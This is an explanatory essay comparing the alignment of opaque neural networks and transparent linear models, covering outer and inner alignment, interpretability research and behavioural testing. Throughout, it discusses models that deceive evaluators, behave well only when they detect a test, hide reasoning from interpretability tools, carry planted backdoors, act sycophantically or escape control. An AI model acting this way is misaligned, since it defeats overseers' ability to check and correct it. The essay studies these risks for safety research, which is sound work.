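# Whether an opaque neural network can be aligned as easily as a transparent linear model

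## Linear models, neural networks and the two halves of alignment

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Most of the systems that researchers now study are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with from a handful to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers automatically by working through examples. Large networks are opaque in the sense that anyone with a copy can read the numbers, but nobody can fully work out from them why the network responds as it does.

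Older statistical methods often produce far simpler models. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a person can check its answer with a pocket calculator. Such models have important uses. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company that fits its models by logistic regression, a linear method, and cites interpretability as a reason. Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty of alignment comes from the opacity of neural networks, and how much would remain if every network were as easy to read as a linear model.

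### Fitting a function to data

Linear models and neural networks are both function approximators, meaning models with adjustable parameters that people fit to data so that the outputs come close to those of a target function. In the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write such a model as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y the output and θ the parameters. Fitting means finding the θ that gives the best approximation. The target function usually has no known formula. For example, nobody can write down the rule for identifying the digit in a photograph of handwriting, but people can supply thousands of photographs labelled with the correct digit.

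Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, breaks training a model into four ingredients: a space of candidate models, a set of training examples, a numerical score for performance on those examples, and an algorithm that looks for a candidate with a good score. For example, the simplest linear model, y = ax + b, could predict ice cream sales (y) from the temperature (x). The candidates are all possible pairs of a and b, and the score is the squared difference between predicted and actual sales. A formula gives the best pair without a search.

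Networks have no such formula. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly while the others stayed the same. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats both steps on successive batches of examples.

Aligning a neural network depends heavily on its training examples, but many different functions can agree on those examples and disagree everywhere else. A network with more parameters than examples could therefore reproduce all the examples and still give nonsense for any new input. Networks with slightly more parameters than examples do behave badly, but much larger ones improve again and usually give sensible outputs for inputs that were not in the training data, which *Deep Learning Is Function Approximation* (Davis, 2024) describes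 as the big empirical surprise of the past decade. The exceptions, where a large network gives a bad output for a new input, account for a good deal of the alignment problem.

A fitted function can also choose actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Davis's example is the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which contains a network that maps board positions to probabilities over moves. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of a word. A policy doesn't have to be a network, since a weighted sum of board features could also rank moves, though probably not well.

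### What a network adds to a weighted sum

Written out in general, the linear model is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, a measurable property of the input such as the number of late payments on an account, and each w is the weight on that feature. The sum often includes a constant, and for yes-or-no questions a threshold turns the total into a decision. One more late payment changes the sum by the same amount whatever the other features are, which makes the model easy to read but also limits it.

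Poole and Mackworth's textbook, in the section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, gives a small example of a function that no linear model can compute. It takes three true-or-false inputs, p, q and r, and outputs "if p then q, otherwise r". Suppose exactly one of q and r is true. When p is true, the output should be true if q is true and false if r is true, so q needs a larger weight than r. When p is false, r needs a larger weight than q. A linear model can't meet both requirements because its weights are the same for every input.

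A neural network gets round this by stacking sums in layers. Each layer forms several weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a nonlinear step, and the results become the inputs of the next layer. The usual step, called relu, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a step of this kind the layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With it, two intermediate units are enough for the example:

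h₁ = relu(p + q − 1)

h₂ = relu(r − p)

output = sigmoid(10h₁ + 10h₂ − 5)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The unit h₁ equals 1 only when p and q are both true, and h₂ equals 1 only when p is false and r is true. The output is above 0.99 when either unit equals 1 and below 0.01 when both equal 0.

A wide enough layer of such units can approximate any continuous function on an interval. This result guarantees only that suitable weights exist. The network might have to be impossibly large, as Cotra points out, or gradient descent might never find the weights.

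A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space. For any one input, some units output zero while the others pass their sums along, so the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum that a person could write down. A linear model uses the same sum for every input, but a ReLU network's sum changes when an input turns on a different set of units. Poole and Mackworth train a network with 512 intermediate units to read handwritten digits, which allows up to 2⁵¹² patterns of units on and off. The transformer, the design behind present language models, is not linear even within small regions, as a commenter on Davis's post noted. Some trained networks are still close to linear overall. Eshbaugh (2025) measures this by training a linear model to imitate a network and computing the R² between the two sets of predictions, which is roughly the share of the variation in the network's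 outputs that the imitation reproduces.

### Seeing the weights and understanding them

A person chose the weights in the example above. Poole and Mackworth also let gradient descent find weights for a network of the same shape, using all eight possible inputs as training data, and one run gave this:

h₁ = relu(2.47p + 0.0000236q − 2.74r + 2.74)

h₂ = relu(3.62p + 4.01q + 0.228r − 3.84)

output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

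The network is right to within about 1 per cent on every input. All eleven of its parameters are visible, but the rule "if p then q, otherwise r" is not apparent from them. Working through the eight cases reveals it. The output leans towards yes by default; h₁ pushes it to no unless p is false and r is true; h₂ is large enough to cancel that push only when p and q are both true. Another training run can produce quite different weights, which would need a new explanation. Poole and Mackworth add that weights as tidy as the hand-made ones do not arise in practice, and that realistic problems involve too many parameters to attempt this kind of explanation. Their digit reader, small by present standards, has 407,050 parameters and gets 97 per cent of unseen digits right. According to Cotra, the largest networks in regular use in 2021 had hundreds of billions.

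Seeing a model's weights is different from understanding them, but the field's vocabulary tends to blur the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines access by what an outside auditor may do. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and look at outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the weights, the activations (the intermediate values, like h₁ and h₂, that an input produces) and the gradients, and can train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper puts source code, documentation and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access. Under both definitions, access is a matter of permission, so every developer has white-box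 access to its own networks whether or not it understands them.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) justifies interpretability research on the premise that safety guarantees are, in principle, easier to obtain for white-box systems than for black-box ones. "White-box" must mean "understood" here, since developers could already inspect the weights.

What would count as understanding? Lipton separates three senses of transparency:

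- *Simulatability*: a person can step through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution.

The eleven-parameter network is easy to simulate, but its parts have no obvious meaning. When people call a model transparent or readable, they generally mean that a person can follow its computation and that the meanings of its parts are known. A model is opaque when its parameters are visible but people cannot fully explain its computation. Linear models are the standard example of transparency, though Lipton doubts that they are always transparent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains in its opening lines that large networks are opaque because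 developers design only the training process, not the abilities that the network gains from it.

### Outer and inner alignment

When people design the training and not the resulting model, the model can depart from their intentions in two places. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual names for these two problems. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they train the model on. Inner alignment means closing the gap between that training objective and the objective the trained model actually pursues.

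Davis gives an example of the outer kind of failure. A capable system keeps improving its estimates of how each possible action will affect the balance of a certain bank account, and it acts on those estimates. If theft or fraud would raise the balance, the system will steer towards them. Its estimates may be excellent, but in Davis's words, "you're approximating the wrong function". A perfectly readable formula for the account balance would lead to the same crimes.

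Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem of inner alignment with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, which is what the programmers want. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. If the agent is then put in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it may go to the doors, or it may go reliably and by good routes to the red objects. The programmers could not have told which it would do from any score in the original mazes.

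Hubinger and colleagues applied the term "inner alignment" only to models that search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer. Whether a model searches in this way depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. A linear model computes one sum and does not search either, so on this strict definition it has no inner alignment problem.

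Later writers use "inner alignment" more loosely. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks how training can guarantee a model that tries to accomplish the objective it was trained on, and one commenter on Davis's post uses the term for generalization beyond the training data. In the broad sense, inner alignment is the match between the training objective and whatever the trained model pursues, by search or otherwise. Some researchers object to dividing alignment into inner and outer parts at all. The broad sense at least allows linear models to be compared with neural networks, because one can ask whether either has learned to respond to doors or to redness.

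### What opacity adds and what it leaves

The question about opacity now has two parts. What difficulty does opacity add to aligning a model, and what difficulty remains without it?

The two examples suggest, as a first guess, that opacity is a problem of the inner half of alignment. Someone who could read the maze agent might discover, before it encountered a blue door, that it had learned to seek "red" instead of "door". Reading the bank-account system would only confirm that it was doing exactly what its designers had specified.

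John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* considers an extreme version of this guess. If researchers had superb tools for reading networks, they could find the network's internal representation of the target they want, find the internal process that searches for plans, and connect the two. Wentworth concludes that this "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem". Outer alignment remains unsolved because someone still has to choose the right target, and he thinks that giving a superintelligent system a slightly wrong one would be fatal.

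The argument depends on two assumptions: that networks form recognizable concepts of the things people care about, and that they contain a general search process that people can point at a new goal. Commenters on the essay doubted the second. One argued that much of a chess engine's strength comes from shortcuts specialized for winning, which would be little use if its owners instead wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible. If trained networks are like that, a person might read one perfectly, see that it had the wrong goal, and still have no easy way to give it another.

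The Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes much the same distinction in describing its own research programme. ARC wants methods that estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. It lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient, meaning a mathematically well-defined function that captures which behaviour people want to reward. Better estimates of a network's behaviour would not supply that function.

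There are three positions on these questions. The first is that people must be able to read a model before they can align it with any confidence. The plan in *Returning to ARC*, to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them to detect and address misalignment, reflects a similar view. The second position is that people can align a network they can't read by giving it plenty of training examples and testing its behaviour carefully. Simplicia, a character in Davis's fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), argues along these lines. The third position is that choosing the objective is hard whether or not the model is readable, and that a readable model would carry out a badly chosen objective just as faithfully as an opaque one.

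Not everyone fits neatly into one of these groups. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) grants that relying on outward behaviour alone has deep flaws, but argues that the methods for reading networks have equally deep ones.

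## The view that a model must be readable before it can be aligned

People who hold the first position accept that testing has some use, but they think it doesn't establish what a model will do in untested situations. They also think some of those situations matter more than all the rest. Their argument has three steps.

Developers can't test a model on every input, and some inputs are unsafe to test at all. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* concerns systems powerful enough to escape human control. The only direct way to test whether such a system would pass up an opportunity to escape is to give it one, and if it escapes, developers may not be able to try again. Nobody can check today, either, how a model would act after someone had cured cancer, or after it had become far more intelligent.

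Two models can behave the same way on every test and still differ elsewhere. For example, a maze agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things could behave the same way in tests where the only red object is the door. In the worst case the match is deliberate, because a model that can recognize a test might behave well only during the test.

A developer who could read a model's computation could tell which of two such models it was without waiting for the input on which their outputs differ. If both are networks of the same design, their weights must differ somewhere, and a person who fully understood the weights could recognize the model from them.

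The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third depends on how much people can come to understand, and even if it holds, it doesn't follow that reading a model is the only way to tell whether it is aligned. Carlsmith is quite confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance and nobody has inspected the friend's brain. Carlsmith counts opacity as one of five things that make a model's behaviour in new situations hard to predict, and he wants developers to combine inspection with systematic study of behaviour. Others consider inspection much more important than he does.

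### Reading a network as engineers read code

Chris Olah was among the first to try to work out systematically what trained networks compute, a field now called mechanistic interpretability. *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021), part of a call for proposals by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, presents his case for it. Olah argues that testing and human feedback can deal with known safety problems, which developers can anticipate or easily observe. For unknown problems, he looks to ordinary software, where engineers also review one another's code, reason about it and sometimes verify it mathematically, which they can do only because they understand the code. He compares a network's parameters to the low-level instructions of a complex program, from which researchers would have to work back to an algorithm that people can follow.

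His example of an unexpected finding comes from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Tests for bias tend to concentrate on a few categories, such as race and gender. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons also found some related to religion, mental health, physical disability and pregnancy. They could also see what some of these neurons did. For example, one related to LGBT status made the phrase "I feel accepted" more likely.

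Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, gave his own reasons in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). He fears that a powerful system will deliberately do something destructive that nobody wanted. He doubts this would surprise people who had a "reasonably complete story" of how the network was thinking, since they could see that the model was behaving well only because they were watching. He thinks such a warning would be a start, though he doesn't claim it would fix the problem. He also thinks even partial understanding could settle much of the argument about how models will behave outside training.

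One of Olah's standards for fully understanding a network is being able to write its weights by hand, from a theory of how it works, without consulting the original. Researchers have tried this on a small part of an image classifier. They found a group of neurons that appeared to detect curves, and setting those neurons' outputs to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3 per cent. Replacing the neurons with a handwritten curve detector restored half of the lost accuracy. Christiano thinks this is the right sort of test but is cautious about the result, because the sample was small and removing neurons outright may do so much damage that even a crude substitute would recover half of it.

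A more exacting proposal, called mechanistic transparency, applies the same idea to a whole network. A tool would convert the network into pseudocode, an outline of a program written for people to read. It would break steps such as "sort" or "detect cats" into simpler and simpler steps, until someone could work out each one with pen and paper. Put back together, the pieces would have to reproduce the original network or something very close to it, and developers would deploy the reconstruction to be safe. This would let developers check a system before it had any opportunity to do harm, without first settling on one method of building aligned AI. Some researchers have since turned to more modest aims, but *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* still defends full understanding as the goal.

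The most prominent recent statement of the view is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He argues that many of the risks of present AI systems result from their opacity, because developers can't rule out behaviour they can't predict. The clearest case he gives is deception. He compares looking for it without looking inside the model to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He adds that opacity makes the danger hard to assess, because as long as nobody can catch a model planning to deceive, people have only theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others laughable.

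Amodei hopes eventually to have a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He describes a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models, and says Anthropic aims to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Olah had described a similar check some years earlier. According to Hubinger's account, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), interpretability lets developers inspect what a model has learned before they release it. If it has learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they can discard it and train another. Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to find the change using only interpretability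 tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

Amodei reports a later trial along these lines at Anthropic. One team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams looked for it. More than one found it, and some of those teams made good use of interpretability tools. The trial is evidence that the tools can help, but not that the teams would have failed without them. The teams also knew that there was a flaw to find.

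### The pneumonia model

A case from medicine shows what readability can do when nobody has planted the flaw. In the mid-1990s an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), tell the story. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived.)

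The team was also trying out a system that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, but one of the rules it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. One of the researchers recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatics home, those patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

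A larger test of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. The asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, so the rule would have improved a model's score.

The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, such as by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which a person could see and change to zero or a positive number.

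Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible kind of readable model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left-hand side is the predicted risk of death, expressed as log odds, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ gives the joint contribution of a pair of features. The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, and the finished model had 56 terms, each of which a person could view as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, but an expert could delete the asthma term or redraw its graph without changing the others. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier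 and more aggressive care.

The graphs show what the model has learned, but recognizing a dangerous pattern takes medical knowledge, and whether a pattern is dangerous depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under normal care. It needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

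The asthma rule was a failure of outer alignment. The model learned to predict deaths among patients who received the usual care, as its training rewarded, but the hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without that care. Opacity can therefore make outer alignment harder as well as inner alignment, because people who can read a model may notice a consequence of their objective that they had overlooked.

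### Read access and write access

The pneumonia researchers could both see and change the asthma weight. With a neural network, people may have one of these abilities without the other. Carlsmith writes that people can predict and control a model's behaviour in new situations much more easily if they understand its internal processes and, ideally, can intervene on them. If a model has motivations, meaning criteria by which it compares possible plans, the ability to see them is read access and the ability to change them is write access.

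With read access, developers could find out directly what aims a model was pursuing, instead of inferring them from behaviour. They would still have to work out what those aims would lead to in a new situation, but knowing the aims would help a great deal. They could also compare training methods by the motivations each produced. But they might discover that a model was plotting against them and still have no training method that reliably stopped it.

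Write access would let developers set the criteria themselves. It probably requires read access, since it's hard to edit something accurately without seeing it. Wentworth's plan to point a network's search process at a chosen target is a proposal for write access.

Present interventions are much cruder. Amodei describes "Golden Gate Claude", a version of one of Anthropic's models in which researchers strengthened the internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its responses kept returning to the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. The researchers could name what they had changed inside the model, and the change had an obvious effect on its behaviour, but this is far from giving a model a chosen goal without changing anything else.

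### Models that only look right

Olah also hoped that people could use interpretability during training to give the model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. For example, a trainer might penalize the maze agent whenever a tool showed that it was choosing its route by redness.

Olah and his co-authors themselves pointed out the danger in this penalty, which depends only on what the tool detects. The network could lower it by no longer using redness, but it could lower it just as much by representing redness in a form the tool doesn't recognize. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano predicts that if people train models not to appear to think certain thoughts, gradient descent will find a way to hide those thoughts. He doesn't know whether any tool could ever withstand that pressure.

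Amodei proposes keeping interpretability out of training and using it like a hidden exam. He says developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the results of a scan. They should also avoid scanning and adjusting the same model too many times, because each round leaks a little information about the exam into the training. This advice is in slight tension with his comparison to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working.

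Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to work out what a model would learn from each piece of training data and intervene so that the model learns only what its developers intend. Its first demonstration, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* covers, used a probe, a small detector trained to recognize when a model is making things up. Goodfire used the probe's output as a source of reward in further training. The critical post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objects that optimizing against any interpretability technique eventually degrades it, but its author is unsure whether Goodfire's method is different enough to avoid this problem.

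The objection is much stronger against training on a tool's results than against auditing, because an audit after training puts little pressure of this kind on the tool. A capable model might still learn to conceal its reasoning without such training, but Christiano thinks this may be extremely hard and that careful observers would probably see it happening.

An honest reading can also be incomplete. Olah gives the example of an auditor looking for bias, who would recognize the problem at once if a neuron for "female" excited a neuron for "nurse" and inhibited one for "doctor". But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and it's much harder to know what to conclude when a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. Christiano expects many neurons to be complicated messes that a person can understand only one small aspect of at a time. Carlsmith adds that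 systems more capable than people may use concepts that people can't grasp at all.

Supporters reply that a partial reading is still useful. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives the example of a version of ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. Before its release, OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was "off", and better tools might have helped them find the cause. This is a good reason to build the tools, but it doesn't establish that a model must be readable before anyone can align it. A partial reading wouldn't meet that requirement, because it can reveal a bad rule but can't show that there are no others. The pneumonia researchers had much the same problem with their neural networks. They knew about the asthma rule and how to correct it, but they still rejected the networks because they had no way to find the other faults.

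## The view that a model can be aligned through its behaviour alone

The pneumonia researchers refused to use a network whose faults they couldn't list, but developers of language models now routinely use such networks. They train a network, test how it behaves and release it if the results are good enough, although nobody can explain most of what it computes. People who hold the second position think developers can get the behaviour they want, and have good reason to expect it to continue, without anyone understanding how the network produces it. The term "behaviour alone" doesn't exclude work on the weights, which some of them use heavily.

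### Limits from the outside

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, assumes that deep networks are opaque and may stay that way. He argues that people can still know much about what such a network can do, because they control its inputs, its training objective and its resources. A network can't use information that it received neither in training nor in use, and it can infer only so much from the information it did receive. For example, no system could reconstruct a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. This remains true when several networks exchange messages in a code that nobody can read, since no network can pass on information it never had.

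Training can also limit a model's abilities. If it penalizes the use of memory and computing time, it should remove abilities that don't help with the task. Drexler compares this to vehicle design, where a race car can't carry many passengers and a bus can't set a land speed record. On this view, stronger optimization can make a system safer, provided that the task is bounded in space, time and scope and the objective penalizes side effects. Somebody has to write that objective, so the argument already assumes a fair amount of outer alignment.

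Drexler wants developers to build large systems out of many specialized services and to watch the traffic between them. A system that organizes food production would ordinarily call on services for cooking and delivery. If it called on one for making neurotoxins, its overseers would get a warning, even if they did not know how the components worked. Outside tools also make a network easier to monitor. A network trained with access to an efficient calculator will tend not to develop its own arithmetic, and people can see when it uses the calculator.

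The bank-account system described earlier would steal if theft raised the balance. A version that could only print a forecast of the balance couldn't steal, whatever its weights contained. Such limits on a system's actions work even when inner alignment has failed.

Drexler's measures fit present models less well than the ones he had in mind. He gave a translation program as an example of a system that would never plan a vehicle's route, but developers now sell single networks that translate, write code and do much else. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Drexler thinks a system with broad knowledge can still keep to a narrow task. But withholding information from such a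 system does little, so most of the safety has to come from restricting its tools and tasks, which also makes a general model less useful. He offers his measures as options and doesn't claim that any of them would be enough.

### Adjusting weights that nobody understands

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further than Drexler and argue that networks are easier to align than people. Belrose made the argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*, and the two then developed it in *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

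Supporters of this view compare training a network to bringing up a child. Parents can't see which of a child's 86 billion neurons are firing or how strongly they connect, so they rely on example, reward and punishment. Children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents wanted, but most people still turn out reasonably considerate. Developers have tools for a network that nobody has for a human brain. They can read and change every weight, and they can use gradient descent to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect whatever measure of error they choose.

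Belrose thinks this also deals with hidden plans. Suppose a network is secretly planning to kill its developers. The plan takes up circuitry that could be doing something useful, and it doesn't improve the training score. Gradient descent acts on every weight, including those that hold the plan, and Belrose believes that it strongly favours the simplest solution that scores well. It should therefore remove the plan even if nobody has noticed it, so Belrose calls gradient descent "almost impossible to trick". Developers can also reset a model and repeat an experiment exactly, which psychologists cannot do with people.

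Supporters of this view also argue from biology that the brain's reward system, though simple enough for genes to encode, gives nearly everyone empathy and parental feeling. They add that developers already train models on much more sophisticated reward signals. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replies that the drives behind compassion might amount to a few hundred lines of pseudocode, but that a simple solution is little help while nobody knows what it is.

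Byrnes also tries to settle the dispute over whether networks are "white boxes" by separating two facts that he hopes everyone accepts. The first is that developers can see all of a language model's weights and run gradient descent on them. The second is that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model reliably outputs "apple" and not "banana", whereas an aeroplane's designers could probably explain fairly quickly why it pitched left in thin air. He doesn't think either fact is enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

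The more serious difficulty is that gradient descent lowers the error only on the training examples. The two agents in the red-door mazes have the same error there, so lowering it does not favour the one that seeks doors. It would likewise do little to remove a hidden plan that took up very little of the network and affected only its later behaviour. Belrose and Pope's argument therefore depends heavily on the claims that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions and that the simplest solution is the one people want.

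Sam Marks questions the second part in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He imagines a model that knows people reward it by pressing a thumbs-up button, which they press exactly when they are happy throughout training. The model might come to value either their happiness or the pressing of the button, and Marks suspects these are about equally simple for a model that knows enough about the world. He accepts many of Belrose and Pope's points, including the advantages of white-box access and control over a model's inputs and rewards. He is also very optimistic about language models that aren't much smarter than people. He worries mainly about systems much smarter than any human, whose work people would find hard to check.

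Byrnes adds that some future systems may keep changing their weights as they work, as brains do, so test results would soon be out of date. Belrose replies that developers could include this kind of learning in their experiments. They could also cut a model's reasoning short, restore an earlier version, or force it to explain itself in human language.

### One standard for both kinds of method

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. According to his 2025 essay, he reasoned that a deceptive model could tell people whatever they wanted to hear, but that faking its internal computation would be much harder, so people had to look inside. He still accepts that behaviour can mislead, but he no longer thinks it follows that people must rely on interpretability, because that argument holds behavioural tests to a strict standard that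 interpretability doesn't meet either.

One of his reasons is that the tools for separating concepts that share neurons make errors and miss things. Researchers also have no independent record of what a network is computing to check their explanations against. Networks seem to contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases alongside their tidier mechanisms. Above all, it's much easier to find evidence of deception than to rule deception out. Nobody knows whether ruling it out would require understanding 90 per cent of the network or 99.99 per cent.

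Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Without major breakthroughs, he doesn't expect either kind of method to reach that level for systems far more intelligent than people. For the powerful but less extreme systems that will probably come first, he recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. For example, a probe that needs little compute could run all the time and trigger a slower check when it detected something suspicious. If two safeguards each missed one bad action in ten, and their failures were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred. But the failures might not be independent if a model was trying to avoid both.

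He also thinks people underrate what they can do from the outside. Developers can put the same question to many copies of a model that can't coordinate, and look for contradictions. They can stage an apparent opportunity to misbehave. They can have a second model read the first one's written reasoning, or edit that reasoning so that the first model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested.

This only partly supports the second position. Nanda agrees that opacity isn't the decisive obstacle, but mostly because he doubts anyone will read networks well enough to remove it. He doesn't think good behaviour in tests is enough.

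### Models that can recognize a test

The problem with the red doors has a general form. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an evaluation E as a finite set of possible exchanges between an evaluator and a model. The model is a policy π_θ(a | h, z), which gives the probability of each response a, given the exchange so far, h, and a signal z that goes with the evaluation, such as a regularity in how evaluators phrase their prompts. The symbol θ stands for whatever fixes the model's behaviour in every situation, for instance its objective. The problem only requires the model's responses to depend on z, so the model doesn't have to think that it is in a test.

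Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes three assumptions: the evaluator sees only behaviour within the evaluation; models can make their behaviour depend on z; and two models, θ and θ′, respond identically throughout the evaluation, whatever signal it gives off, but differently elsewhere. No analysis of the test results can therefore distinguish θ from θ′.

The proof is short. The probability that the evaluation produces a particular exchange h of t steps is

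P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | E) ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz

where the product runs from step 1 to step t, oᵢ is the evaluator's message at step i, aᵢ is the model's response, and hᵢ₋₁ is everything before them. The first two factors depend only on the evaluation. The third is the same for both models by assumption. Every possible set of results is therefore exactly as likely with θ as with θ′, and running the same evaluation a million times wouldn't help.

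The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Tests obviously can't separate two models that agree on every test, and the maze agents show this even though they don't recognize when they are being tested. The signal z makes the problem worse, because a test can fail to separate the models even when its questions are realistic. Even if developers copied real users' requests word for word, a model could treat the copies differently if something else in its input revealed the test.

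Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that cross a 10-by-10 grid containing deadly lava and a bridge. Visible guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time after deployment. Three agents look safe in the tests. The first avoids lava everywhere. The second has learned to navigate by the guardrails and fails without them. The third takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and otherwise takes a risky shortcut through the lava to save steps. An evaluator who thought of removing the guardrails would expose the second and third agents, but agents could also rely on a cue that no evaluator had thought of.

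A second result limits how far a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use:

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

V is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any kind of response. I(Z; R) is the amount of information that the model's observations Z carry about the regime R, which is either testing or real use. If the two regimes are equally likely beforehand, I(Z; R) ranges from 0, when the observations give no information about the regime, to about 0.69 in natural units, when they identify it with certainty. At 0.005, no kind of response can be more than ten percentage points more common in use than in testing. People who rely on tests can therefore get stronger guarantees by making the tests more realistic. But to lower this limit from ten points to a tenth of a point, the information would have to fall to 0.0000005, and even a tenth of a point is a lot if the response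 is catastrophic.

The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces models like θ′. Santos-Grueiro made one by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. It complied perfectly when prompts openly signalled an evaluation, and diverged when they only implied one. Standard training methods can therefore produce such a model when someone tries to make one. Belrose and Pope could accept all of this and still maintain that gradient descent will favour a simpler and better-behaved model when nobody is trying to produce one like θ′, because the theorem leaves open whether training has a bias that determines how models behave outside the tests.

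Drexler's argument is also consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns what evaluators can infer, and a system with no means of doing harm is safe whether it is θ or θ′. The theorem does not prove that interpretability would succeed where tests fail. Santos-Grueiro thinks verification would need some evidence beyond inputs and outputs, but regards it as an open problem to show that any internal feature corresponds to robust alignment.

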